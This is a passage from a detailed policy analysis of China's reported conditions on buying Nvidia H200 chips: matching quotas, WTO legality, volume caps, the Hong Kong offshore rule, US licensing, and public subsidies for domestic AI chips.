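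The quota's unit also affects how chipmakers set prices. A quota by number guarantees them a volume of sales, so they can charge more. If the price in the example rose from $15,000 to $18,000, the tax on each H200 would rise from about $2,600 to $3,900. A quota by spending instead guarantees the industry as a whole the same revenue whatever the price. Buyers required to spend $4.6 billion would get about 309,000 chips at the old price and 257,000 at the new one.

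### How buyers could get around it

If the quota counted chips, companies would look for the cheapest one that qualified. If officials accepted a simple inference card costing $2,000, buyers could match 400,000 H200s with 171,000 cards for about $340 million, or 3% of what they spent on Nvidia's chips, and leave the cards unused. A quota based on computing power would prevent this, but buyers would then favour chips with a high peak speed and little memory, which are cheap to make but perform worse in practice than that speed suggests.

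Leaving domestic chips idle would defeat much of the proposal's purpose. Wang and Delach summarise a Chinese argument that domestic chipmakers need market scale, experience of real deployments and feedback from developers. An unused chip adds to sales but provides no such experience or feedback. The July division by task avoids this problem, because a company that has to run inference on Chinese chips will buy as many as the work requires and use them. In January, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing tells companies to pause H200 purchases* suggested that companies subject to a ratio could divide the work the same way, but a ratio alone would not make them do so.

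Companies could meet a quota based on spending by inflating prices. Alibaba, for example, released its own high-end AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E, early in 2026. If its cloud business bought chips from its chip business at double the usual price, it would meet the quota with half as many chips, and the money would stay within the group. Officials could refuse to count sales between related companies, but this would penalise Alibaba for developing the kind of product Beijing wants.

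Resale is harder to stop. A company could buy 10,000 Huawei chips to qualify for H200s, then sell the Huawei chips at a discount to a smaller company that would otherwise have ordered 10,000 from Huawei. Huawei's total sales would not change. Officials could require the first buyer to keep the chips for several years, but they would then have to track the chips.

The price of smuggled chips limits how heavy the tax can be. According to BNN Bloomberg, in December 2025 an eight-chip H200 module was to cost about 1.5 million yuan through official channels and more than 1.75 million on the grey market, a difference of about 31,000 yuan (roughly $4,500) per chip. A hidden tax of $2,600 would leave the official route cheaper, while one of $14,000 would make the grey market a better deal for buyers willing to take the legal risk and go without Nvidia's support. Grey-market prices had risen a great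 deal by October, which would have allowed a heavier tax.

### Evidence from solar panels and car batteries

No study has measured the effects of a matching quota for AI chips, but India's solar auctions provide a useful comparison. The Indian government auctioned contracts for solar power and required the winners of some auctions, but not others, to use solar cells and panels made in India. *The short-term costs of local content requirements in the Indian solar auctions* (Probst, Anatolitis and colleagues, 2020) compared auctions of both kinds held between 2014 and 2017 and found that the requirement raised the cost of solar power per kilowatt-hour by about 6%.

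The premium on the panels must have been larger, since they account for only part of the cost of solar power. If they made up half of it, 6% on the electricity would correspond to about 12% on the panels. The study measures short-term costs and does not show whether Indian manufacturers later became competitive. An Indian developer also had to run its panels to earn anything, whereas a Chinese cloud company could leave its domestic chips unused.

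India's experience also shows that buyers may switch to products the rules exempt. An earlier phase of the programme required Indian-made equipment for projects using crystalline silicon panels, the most common kind, but exempted thin-film panels. Many developers imported thin-film panels instead.

The case for accepting such costs is that manufacturers improve with practice. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) examined this for electric car batteries. For several years, China had limited its subsidies to cars with batteries from approved suppliers, a list that left out the big Korean and Japanese makers. The study inferred what each battery cost to make from data on car models and their battery suppliers, using a model of how buyers choose cars and companies set prices. It estimated that costs fell by about 7.5% each time a producer's accumulated experience doubled,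 after allowing for technical progress across the industry.

At the same rate as for batteries, a chipmaker that had made a million chips would cut its costs by a little under 2% if a quota brought it 171,000 extra orders, and by about 7% if it brought 933,000. But chips may not follow the battery pattern, and a chipmaker that can already sell everything it makes would gain no extra production experience from more orders.

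### Whether trade law allows it

China belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and a mandatory matching quota would probably break WTO rules. Article III:5 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits internal regulations on the "mixture, processing or use" of products that require a specified amount or proportion to come from domestic sources. In 1994 a GATT panel found that an American law breached this article by penalising cigarette makers unless at least 75% of their tobacco was grown in the United States. China could argue that buying two kinds of chip is neither mixing nor processing them, and that the quota does not require companies to use them.

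That argument would not work against the Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures (TRIMs Agreement), which prohibits rules that make a company buy or use domestic products, whether they specify particular products, their volume or their value. The prohibition covers rules that a company must follow to obtain an advantage, and permission to import H200s would very likely count as one. The quota would therefore be just as unlawful with Nvidia's share at 70 percent as at 30 percent, whether officials counted chips or dollars. China might reply that the quota is not an investment measure, but Article III:4 of the GATT, on which this prohibition is based, separately bars rules that favour domestic goods over imports.

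China also made a more specific promise in its 2001 WTO accession protocol, which bars it from making import approval depend on local content or other performance requirements, or on whether competing domestic suppliers exist. The rule on domestic suppliers may also apply to the necessity test, since officials reportedly ask buyers why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

Beijing would most likely defend the requirement on national security grounds. Article XXI of the GATT lets a government take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, including in an "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that it could review whether such an emergency existed and whether the measure was plausibly connected to it. In 2022, panels rejected the United States' argument that national security justified its tariffs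 on steel and aluminium.

A matching quota is hard to justify with this defence, because if the H200 has a back door, buying Huawei chips alongside it does not make it any safer. The fear of another American cut-off gives China a better argument, since steady orders would help keep domestic suppliers in business. India made a similar argument for its solar rules. It said that relying on imported cells put its energy supply at risk, so it could use an exception for products in short supply. WTO judges rejected this in 2016 because India could still buy plenty of cells from abroad. China could respond that Washington has actually cut off its chip supply, more than once.

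Nvidia cannot challenge the proposal at the WTO, because only governments can file complaints there. The United States is poorly placed to file one. When China challenged American chip export controls at the WTO in 2022, the United States replied that the organisation should not judge national security decisions. It would have to explain why the WTO should judge China's.

Complainants have proved unwritten rules before. Argentina made companies promise to export more, invest locally or use more local content before it let their imports in, though no published law required this. BMW, for example, ended up exporting rice. The European Union, the United States and Japan proved the practice with officials' public statements, company records and press reports, and won. In China, no official has spoken publicly about a matching quota, and no company has admitted to accepting one. A panel also needs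 to know the precise content of a measure before it can rule on it, and the only reported ratio has neither a stated unit nor a clear direction.

The Argentine case took more than two and a half years from the first complaint to the final ruling. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a government that loses can now appeal and leave the case unresolved. WTO remedies also normally apply only to the future, and Nvidia had already replaced the H200 with a newer generation before Beijing began discussing the quota.

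## Limits on how many chips and where they may be kept

Under a matching quota, a company could have bought more H200s by also buying more Chinese chips. Doing so would not loosen the two other limits reporters described, a volume cap and an offshore rule. A volume cap limits how many H200s companies may buy, either each or in total, but not where they keep them. The offshore rule is the reported instruction to keep most purchased H200s outside mainland China, for example in Hong Kong. This rule alone would let a company own any number of H200s, as long as most of them stayed off the mainland.

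Reports are often unclear about whether a cap applies to every chip a company buys or only to those that enter the mainland. The table shows the difference for an illustrative cap of 20,000 chips per company.

| What the company owns | Cap on purchases | Cap on mainland imports | Offshore rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 on the mainland | Within the cap | Within the cap | Broken |
| 10,000 on the mainland, 40,000 in Hong Kong | Over the cap | Within the cap | Kept |
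| 25,000 on the mainland, 30,000 in Hong Kong | Over the cap | Over the cap | Kept |

### The volume cap

Nikkei Asia reported on 15 January 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the central government was drafting rules to control the total number of advanced AI chips that Chinese companies could buy from foreign makers. Reuters could not verify the report and Nvidia declined to comment, according to Çelebi (2026), in *China drafts rules to restrict Nvidia H200 AI chip acquisitions*. Such rules would be milder than that week's customs instruction because they would let some chips in, but broader because they would presumably cover AMD's chips as well as the H200. Nikkei did not give a figure for the limit, and no such rules have been published since.

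The Information gave the first number in July, when it forecast a total of fewer than 200,000 chips. That number may never have become a fixed limit. For comparison, The Straits Times noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors.

ByteDance and Tencent had each received roughly 10,000 H200s by August, the first sizable deliveries. The Financial Times reported that a few other companies could soon get similar shipments, according to the Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). These numbers are very small compared with the orders Chinese companies had placed by December 2025.

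| Stage | Chips | Share of two million orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders by December 2025 | Over 2 million | 100% |
| US licences by May 2026, including AMD chips | 879,000 | 44% |
| Chinese approvals reported in January | Over 400,000 | 20% |
| Chinese approvals expected in July | Under 200,000 | Under 10% |
| Received by ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | 1% |

The orders for two million chips probably overstate what companies needed. Buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order have a reason to ask for more than they need, and companies placed these orders before either government had approved anything. But at least some of the demand was real. ByteDance's reported budget of 100 billion yuan for Nvidia chips in 2026 would have bought more than half a million H200s at $27,000 each. The number of chips companies requested in their July applications would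 be a better measure of demand, but no total has been published.

Even without China's limits, American limits would have left most of the orders unfilled. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* calculated in May that ten approved companies, with 75,000 chips each, could buy 750,000 at most. But a company that brings 10,000 chips into the mainland has used only 13% of its American allowance, so Beijing's limit is the tighter one for chips kept there.

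The shipments suggest a limit of about 10,000 chips per company, though nobody has reported such a rule. ByteDance and Tencent received about the same number despite their different needs, and in November a Reuters source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If ByteDance and Tencent had received a second batch of the same size by then, their totals should have been nearer 20,000. However, the shipments might have been a first instalment that officials never followed up.

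An equal allotment would also be hard to reconcile with the July forecast. Only about ten Chinese companies had American clearance, and 10,000 chips for each would total 100,000. To get close to 200,000, Beijing would have needed to approve a second round or more buyers. Some of the difference may be chips that officials expected companies to buy and keep in Hong Kong, though the July reports did not mention this.

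A company with 10,000 H200s could complete only about four large training runs a year, even if it used the chips for nothing else. This is based on the earlier calculation for a model with 500 billion weights. Each run would take 87 days, compared with under 12 days on 75,000 chips if the work spread perfectly across them. Researchers usually need to run many smaller experiments before a large run, and doing those on the same 10,000 chips would leave less time for large runs.

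A national ceiling of 200,000 chips would force officials to decide which companies would make the best use of them, since every chip that ByteDance got would be one that DeepSeek could not have. A ceiling of 10,000 per company would avoid that choice, but a start-up with a few hundred engineers would have the same limit as a conglomerate that wanted half a million chips. Companies would also have a reason to apply again through subsidiaries, unless officials counted the whole group as one buyer.

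Either kind of ceiling is much easier to enforce than the limits on use, because customs officers can count chips at the border, except those that are smuggled in.

### The offshore rule

According to the same Financial Times report, published on 18 August, American licences allowed companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of these outside the mainland to support domestic chipmakers. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel, 2026) adds that regulators had told companies they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there.

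Other outlets used firmer language. TechRepublic wrote that Beijing had "instructed" companies to put the bulk of their chips in Hong Kong, and The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* also described an instruction. Goel's account describes a preference about the mainland and a permission about Hong Kong, which fall somewhat short of an order. The difference may be small in practice, since a company that ignored the preference would still need the NDRC's approval to bring its chips in. But it affects whether a company that left its allowance unused would be doing anything wrong.

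The meaning of "most" also depends on the total it is measured against. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* uses the number of chips the US allows each company to buy. On that reading, ByteDance could keep 10,000 chips on the mainland even if it never bought another, because they are only a tenth of the 100,000 it may buy. If officials instead measured against the chips a company owned, ByteDance would have to hold more than 10,000 in Hong Kong to keep 10,000 on the mainland.

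Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs territory, so mainland officials treat a shipment from Hong Kong to Shenzhen as an import. The Next Web reports that the city handled more than half of China's chip imports, worth about $124 billion, between January and May 2026. At that rate, Hong Kong handles chips equal in value to 600,000 H200s in about 20 days.

Engineers in Beijing or Shanghai can use a computer in Hong Kong over a network, so distance matters little if the whole training run takes place in Hong Kong. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry ten trillion fragments of training text, or 40 terabytes at about four bytes each, in about nine hours. When training ends, the same connection can send the weights of a 500-billion-weight model, a terabyte of data, to the mainland in about 13 minutes. Splitting one run between Hong Kong and the mainland would be much harder,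 because the two halves would have to exchange corrections to the weights after every step, and sending a full set would take about 13 minutes each time.

China's data laws treat sending personal data from the mainland to Hong Kong as a transfer abroad, which can require a contract, a certificate or a government security assessment. Public web pages raise far fewer problems, so the reported limit to public data makes Hong Kong easier to use.

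The offshore rule creates demand for domestic chips mainly because Hong Kong lacks the room and electricity to run many H200s, so it partly works as another volume cap. If a company could train all its models in Hong Kong, it would need no more Huawei chips than if its H200s were in Shanghai. The rule may also serve a security purpose, since any back door in the chips would be further from mainland networks, but the Financial Times reported that the reason was to support domestic chipmakers.

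### Why Hong Kong cannot run them all

Each H200 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia reportedly had roughly 500,000 of them in stock in August, which would together draw up to 350 megawatts. The chips alone would take up to 60% of the installed capacity of Hong Kong's data centres, which is about 581 megawatts according to TechRepublic, citing Tom's Hardware.

The chips also need servers with ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H200 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and the table uses that rating. The second row shows a company that buys 100,000 chips and keeps 10,000 on the mainland.

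| H200s in Hong Kong | Chips alone | Complete servers | Servers' share of installed capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 13 MW | 2% |
| 90,000 | 63 MW | 115 MW | 20% |
| 500,000 | 350 MW | 638 MW | 110% |
| 600,000 | 420 MW | 765 MW | 132% |

Servers rarely draw maximum power all the time. At 80% of maximum, 500,000 chips would still need 510 megawatts, or 88% of the city's capacity. Operators usually state capacity as the power available to the computers, which excludes cooling. If cooling and electrical losses added 40%, 500,000 chips at full load would need about 890 megawatts from the grid.

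Banks, cloud companies and other tenants already use much of the installed capacity. If a tenth of that capacity were free, Hong Kong could run about 46,000 H200s, half of what a single company with 90,000 chips would want to put there. The actual number may be lower, because many older data centres supply only 5 to 10 kilowatts to each rack, and one H200 server can need a rack's entire supply.

A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that everyone needed the chips but struggled to find a way to use them in Hong Kong, and hoped Beijing would gradually loosen its control. Boxed chips draw no power, so the city can store far more H200s than it could run.

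### Whether American and Chinese terms conflict

Some accounts say that American licences require buyers to use the H200 inside China, while Beijing wants them to use it elsewhere. The American requirement remains unconfirmed. Goel's list of the US terms includes security procedures, a ban on military use and proof of sufficient stock in the United States, but no requirement about location.

The claim may exaggerate something real. The eased American policy does not cover Chinese companies' data centres in other countries, so a company that wanted to put its H200s in Malaysia to satisfy Beijing would have trouble getting a licence. Putting them in Hong Kong avoids this problem because American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, while Chinese customs treats it as outside the mainland.

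| Location | American position | Chinese position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mainland China | Case-by-case licence | Import approval, so far for small batches |
| Hong Kong | Case-by-case licence | Reportedly allowed |
| A Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | Satisfies the offshore rule as reported |

On 31 May BIS removed any doubt about other countries. It stated that companies with headquarters in China or Macau need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. According to Goel, the purpose was to close a possible loophole through which foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could get chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell. Beijing criticised the statement, but lawyers considered it more a clarification than a new restriction, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

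The Next Web argues that a Hong Kong data centre would otherwise have opened this loophole. That seems mistaken, because American rules already required a licence for advanced chips going to Hong Kong, whoever owned the data centre. The clarification matters much more for Singapore or Malaysia.

Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule on remote access added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. A Chinese company that must keep its H200s off the mainland now has even fewer places to put them besides Hong Kong.

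Individual licences could still cause a narrower conflict. Applicants have to describe the buyer's physical security. BIS would learn little about a warehouse or rented hall in Hong Kong from a description of a guarded data centre in Shanghai, so it might want to approve a change of site. No report gives the terms of a particular licence in enough detail to show whether a buyer can move its chips freely between two such sites.

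### Deliveries and stock by November

The latest figure for the stock in Hong Kong is the 600,000 chips that Reuters reported on 6 November. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s, mostly for Chinese customers. The two figures probably cover largely the same chips. If the stocks were separate, about 1.1 million H200s would have been waiting for Chinese buyers, more than all the Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had licensed by May.

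Kessler told Congress in mid-July that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had arrived, and his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). For the Hong Kong stock to reach 600,000 by early November, about 37,000 chips would have had to arrive every week. Nvidia had enough in stock for that, but each batch also had to pass through the United States for testing. Alternatively, Kessler may have counted only chips delivered to buyers, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

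Deliveries to the mainland were much smaller. The two named recipients account for about 20,000 chips. Reuters did not say how many companies "several" meant, but five companies at the same average would have received 50,000. Nvidia's revenue from May to October implies that it sold at most roughly 122,000 licensed chips to China, some of which may have stayed in Hong Kong. Therefore, probably between 20,000 and 100,000 chips entered the mainland with both governments' permission, or at most about a twentieth of the original orders.

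Nvidia's halt in shipments, announced on 17 November, made the chips already in Hong Kong more important. If licensed Chinese buyers own them, Beijing could let them into the mainland by raising its cap, provided the American licences allow the move. If Nvidia or an unlicensed distributor still owns them, Beijing's approval would not be enough, because the chips would first have to be sold.

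## Public money for domestic chips

The purchase conditions restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips. Central and local governments also spend money to make domestic chips more plentiful and cheaper to use. Some of that money pays for factories, equipment and research, which usually take several years to increase supply. The rest cuts costs for companies that run or rent the chips, which raises demand almost at once. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can make, discounts for users mostly let the chipmakers raise prices.

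### The package reported in December 2025

On 12 December 2025, four days after Trump cleared the H200, Bloomberg reported that China was considering incentives for its chip industry worth 200 billion to 500 billion yuan ($28 billion to $70 billion). Financial Express' *China prepares $70 bn in chip sector incentives* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's report, describes subsidies and other financing support. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, and officials had not settled the amount or chosen the companies. The package would be separate from the 344 billion yuan national chip fund, according to a summary by 外汇交易员 (2025), a Chinese financial news account.

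There is no sign that Beijing adopted the package in 2026. The closest it came to an announcement was on 6 March, when Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, told reporters that investment in a group of major projects would reach "hundreds of billions or even trillions of yuan". That figure covered chips, satellite internet, passenger aircraft and the national computing network combined, according to CCTV+'s *China-NPC Briefing/Emerging Industries* (2026). Caixin Global's *China’s Trillion Yuan Bet on the Future of Semiconductors* (2026) treats the statement as a promise of government money, but Zheng did not say how much of the investment the government would pay for.

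In December 2022, three sources told Reuters that China was working on more than 1 trillion yuan of support for chips over five years, mainly subsidies and tax credits, according to The Korea Times' *China readying $143 bil. package for its chip firms* (2022). Beijing is not known to have announced such a package since, which is a reason for caution about later reports.

### The national chip fund

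The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is much better documented. Its third phase was incorporated on 24 May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) from the central government, state banks and state enterprises, according to company registration data reported by Fortune (2024). The finance ministry holds the largest stake. The six largest state banks proposed to contribute a combined 114 billion yuan, a third of the total, according to The Standard.

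The fund buys shares in companies, so the 344 billion yuan is not a grant. If an investment succeeds, the state can sell its shares and get its money back. The fund subsidizes a company when it accepts worse terms than a private investor would. For example, if it invested 450 million yuan and accepted a return of 3% a year when private investors would have wanted 10%, the subsidy would be worth about 32 million yuan a year.

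The first phase of China's Big Fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, and the second raised about 200 billion in 2019. Both spent heavily on factories. The first put 60–70% of its capital into chip manufacturing and about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce. The second's largest investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker. The third has turned to parts of the supply chain where China depends most on foreign companies. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) lists its three areas as advanced packaging, equipment and materials, and AI computing chips.

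In one of these deals, the fund invested 450 million yuan in Piotech Jianke, which develops machines for stacking and bonding the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Without enough of this memory, a Chinese company can't build many competitive AI chips, however good its processor design is. The fund has also backed several small designers of AI processors and networking chips.

It is unclear how much the third phase has spent. TrendForce's August 2026 review gives the size of only two investments, which come to 750 million yuan, or about 0.2% of the fund. The fund has made other deals, but funds of this kind normally invest over many years, so counting all 344 billion yuan as money already received by chipmakers would greatly overstate the total.

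### Cheaper electricity, computing vouchers and procurement

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that ran on domestic chips. Technology companies had complained to regulators about the cost of using those chips, most of which need more power than Nvidia's, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *China, subsidies to reduce bills for those not using Nvidia Ai chips*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* relayed that the provinces also offered cash grants large enough to cover a data centre's operating costs for about a year.

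The reports do not specify whether a company that adds a few H200s to a data centre with domestic chips would lose the discount for the whole site or only for the racks that hold the H200s. If it would lose the discount for the whole site, it has a good reason to put its H200s in a separate building.

Smaller companies usually rent chips, and cities give them computing vouchers that cover part of the bill. FPRI (2025), an American foreign policy institute, puts the typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000. In some places, small companies can recover up to 80% of their rental fees, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. Shanghai sets aside 1 billion yuan a year, enough for roughly 700 to 1,000 typical vouchers, according to GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026).

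Vouchers help Chinese chipmakers less than the electricity discount does. The general descriptions of the vouchers include no requirement that the rented machines contain domestic chips, so a voucher could help pay for time on an Nvidia processor. The analyst Charlie Chai told the Financial Times, in a report excerpted by OODA Loop, that "the voucher is helpful to address the cost barrier", but it does not make computing power less scarce. A more direct policy, drafted by the city of Beijing in 2024 and covered by Jiang for the South China Morning Post, would have subsidised local companies' purchases of domestic graphics processors.

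Some newer vouchers subsidise the use of AI models rather than subsidising chips or computing time directly. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, began to cover up to 65% of what companies there pay to use AI models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). This helps domestic chipmakers only if the model's provider runs it on their chips.

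Since 1 January 2026, products made in China have also received a price preference in government procurement. When a public body compares bids, it takes 20% off the Chinese product's price. A Chinese server offered at 1.2 million yuan counts as 960,000 and beats a foreign one at 1 million, but the public body still pays 1.2 million. A Chinese product can therefore cost up to 25% more than a foreign one and remain competitive, according to China Briefing's *New Procurement Rules Favor “Made in China”*.

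The preference depends on where a product is made. Chen, reporting on the draft for the South China Morning Post, noted that the maker's ownership did not matter. A server assembled in China around foreign chips might qualify, unless the standard for servers also covers their components. The preference probably changes little for the H200, because many of the public bodies that apply it were already on the reported list of barred buyers, and the big internet companies that want the chip do not buy through government tenders.

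### The $295 billion data-centre plan

The largest sum is in a plan that Bloomberg reported on 9 June 2026. The NDRC and other agencies were drafting plans for a network of AI data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, and domestic suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips. Government bonds and state investment funds would supply most of the money, and bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* states that the plan was in early discussions and its details could change.

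Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objects that officials gave the same figure in January 2025, when they issued guidelines on data infrastructure and projected that the work would "drive" about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. That wording could include private companies' spending, which Bloomberg's figure leaves out, so the two figures may not cover the same money. In any case, the 80% share for domestic technology and the details of the financing were more informative than the total.

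Such a plan would bring chipmakers very large orders. If half of the 2 trillion yuan went on technology and domestic suppliers received 80% of that, they would earn 160 billion yuan a year. If half of this paid for AI chips at $15,000 each, the data centres would buy nearly 800,000 a year, about as many as Huawei shipped in all of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* warns that limited domestic chip production could hold the plan back.

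The other 20% would not necessarily go to Nvidia, because the reported limits on state-owned buyers and on state-funded data centres would both apply.

### What each measure pays for

| Measure | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Status | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Package of 200–500 billion yuan | Not settled | Chip companies, not yet chosen | Not settled | Proposed | Probably supply |
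| Big Fund, third phase, 344 billion yuan | Finance ministry, state banks and state enterprises | Companies in which it buys shares | An investment decision | Committed, partly invested | Supply |
| Electricity discount of up to 50% | Local governments | Large data centres | Running on domestic chips | Reported in effect, total unknown | Demand |
| Computing vouchers, 1 billion yuan a year in Shanghai | City governments | Mostly small companies | Renting computing power | Announced, amount spent unknown | Demand |
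| 20% procurement preference | The public body that buys | Sellers of goods made in China | Winning a tender | In force, no fixed sum | Demand |
| Data-centre plan, 2 trillion yuan | Mainly the state, through bonds and funds | Data-centre operators and their suppliers | Construction and equipment orders | Proposed | Demand |

Adding these sums would count some money twice, because the data-centre plan would draw on state investment funds and companies could spend their vouchers in the data centres it builds. Zheng's March figure covers chip projects and the computing network together. Other official totals are broader. The figure of more than 7 trillion yuan that China's State Council published for investment in 2026 includes power grids, schools and hospitals. Yuyuan Tiantian's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* relays an estimate that 4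 trillion yuan will be invested in the computing network by 2030, mostly by companies.

### How far the electricity discount goes

According to Tom's Hardware, the discount cut the price of electricity to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. If the discount was the full 50%, a data centre with foreign chips pays about 0.8 yuan. These prices can be applied to the earlier training example, in which 10,000 H200s did the same work as about 16,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

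An H200 server draws up to 1,275 watts per chip. No published figure compares the 910C's power use directly with the H200's, but it can be estimated from a comparison with a newer Nvidia system. CloudMatrix, which links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips, uses 2.5 times as much energy per unit of computing as Nvidia's GB200 system, according to SemiAnalysis research reported by Aigazine. The GB200 system needs about 0.8 watts for each trillion 16-bit operations a second. CloudMatrix would therefore need about 2 watts for the same work, or about 1,600 watts for each chip performing 800 trillion operations a second.

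| Chips running at full power for a year | Electricity used | Cost at 0.8 yuan | Cost at 0.4 yuan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H200s | 112 million kWh | 89 million yuan | Not eligible |
| 16,700 Ascend 910Cs | 234 million kWh | 187 million yuan | 94 million yuan |

The discount cuts the extra cost of powering the Huawei chips rather than the H200s from 98 million yuan a year to about 4 million, a reduction of roughly 96%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei's chips reach only 30% of their peak speed while the H200s reach 40%. If both reached 40%, 12,500 Huawei chips would be enough, and at the discounted price they would cost 19 million yuan a year less to power than the H200s.

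Halving the electricity price offsets the extra consumption of any chip that needs up to twice as much electricity for the same work. The Financial Times compared Chinese chips with the H20, and Tom's Hardware reports its finding as 30–50% more power for the Chinese chips. At 50% more, a data centre would still pay 25% less for electricity than it would with H20s at full price. Wccftech describes the same chips as 30–50% less efficient, which is a bigger gap. A chip that is 50% less efficient needs twice the power for the same work, so the discount would only just cover the difference.

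Electricity is a small part of the total cost, however. An H200 uses about $6,300 of electricity over five years at the full price, compared with a purchase price of $27,000. To match the H200s on total cost, the Huawei chips would have to sell for about $12,100 each without the electricity discount and about $16,000 with it, so the discount is worth about $3,900 per Huawei chip to the buyer.

This costs the province about 5,600 yuan per chip per year, or 5.6 billion yuan a year for a million chips. China can afford this more easily than most countries because it has plenty of electricity and too few advanced chips. Trivium China (2025) calls cheap power one of the country's few advantages over the United States in AI infrastructure.

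### Why Beijing uses subsidies and conditions together

Without the purchase conditions, a subsidy would have to be large enough to make companies prefer domestic chips. In the example, Huawei would still have to charge less than about $16,000 per chip, and even then, a company with too few engineers to adapt its software might choose Nvidia. If the conditions bar a company from using new H200s for inference, a subsidy only has to make domestic chips affordable for that work, even if Nvidia's are better value.

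Without subsidies, AI companies would have to pay the full cost of complying with the conditions. According to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025), companies faced higher power costs after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips in September 2025, and local governments paid part of the difference after companies complained. This electricity discount mainly compensated companies for an order they already had to follow. It may have created some extra demand for domestic chips, since cheaper power lets a company run more of them, but much of the demand would have existed anyway.

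Subsidies also make it harder to justify buying an H200. If "necessary" means that no domestic chip can do the work at an acceptable cost, a company must subtract the $3,900 subsidy from the cost of each Huawei chip when making its case. The subsidy would also have lowered the cost to companies of a matching quota, had Beijing imposed one.

The conditions reduce the risk of investing in domestic chip production. A company that develops memory-bonding machines needs chipmakers to buy them, and those chipmakers need customers for their AI processors. The state can finance the machines, but it wastes the money if ByteDance and Alibaba buy only from Nvidia. In May 2026, nine types of domestic AI chip passed a government security review, and Bloomberg expected the approvals to open up sectors with stricter security requirements. A chipmaker can therefore point to several groups of likely buyers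 before it asks for capital.

This works only while the conditions last and production can grow. When domestic chips are scarce, a discount helps the company that gets them but leaves another without any. TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026) reported on 3 December that the three companies were moving part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives. Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 two weeks earlier, so the shift is weak evidence that subsidies persuaded them. It would also add orders when industry insiders quoted in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* were unsure whether domestic manufacturers had enough capacity.

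### Waste and fraud in earlier funds

China's record gives good reason to doubt that more money will produce proportionally more chips. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the RAND Corporation by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), reports that in 2022 investigators accused senior managers connected with the Big Fund of steering billions to favoured companies and embezzling state money. In a separate scandal, Wuhan Hongxin, a company that planned to make advanced chips, collapsed after receiving large investments it was not qualified for.

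The study also describes problems other than fraud. Local governments often require their investment funds to invest locally, so several cities may finance similar factories while a better company elsewhere goes without. The funds typically last six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult hardware need 12 to 15. More than half of local funds used contracts that required start-ups to buy back their shares if they missed revenue or stock market targets. Such contracts make the investment much like a loan and discourage start-ups from doing risky research.

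Announced sums can also be much larger than actual investment. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 government funds, of which only 26% had reached their target size by 2021 and about a third had made at least one investment. By 2025, commitments to such funds exceeded 13 trillion yuan, but the funds had invested only about half of that.

The Big Fund's first phase did better than most, reporting a return of 125% on its investments between 2014 and 2019. This suggests that the money did not just disappear, though a fund can make a large profit on rising share prices while some of its managers steal from it. The return is also weak evidence of whether the companies became less dependent on foreign technology.

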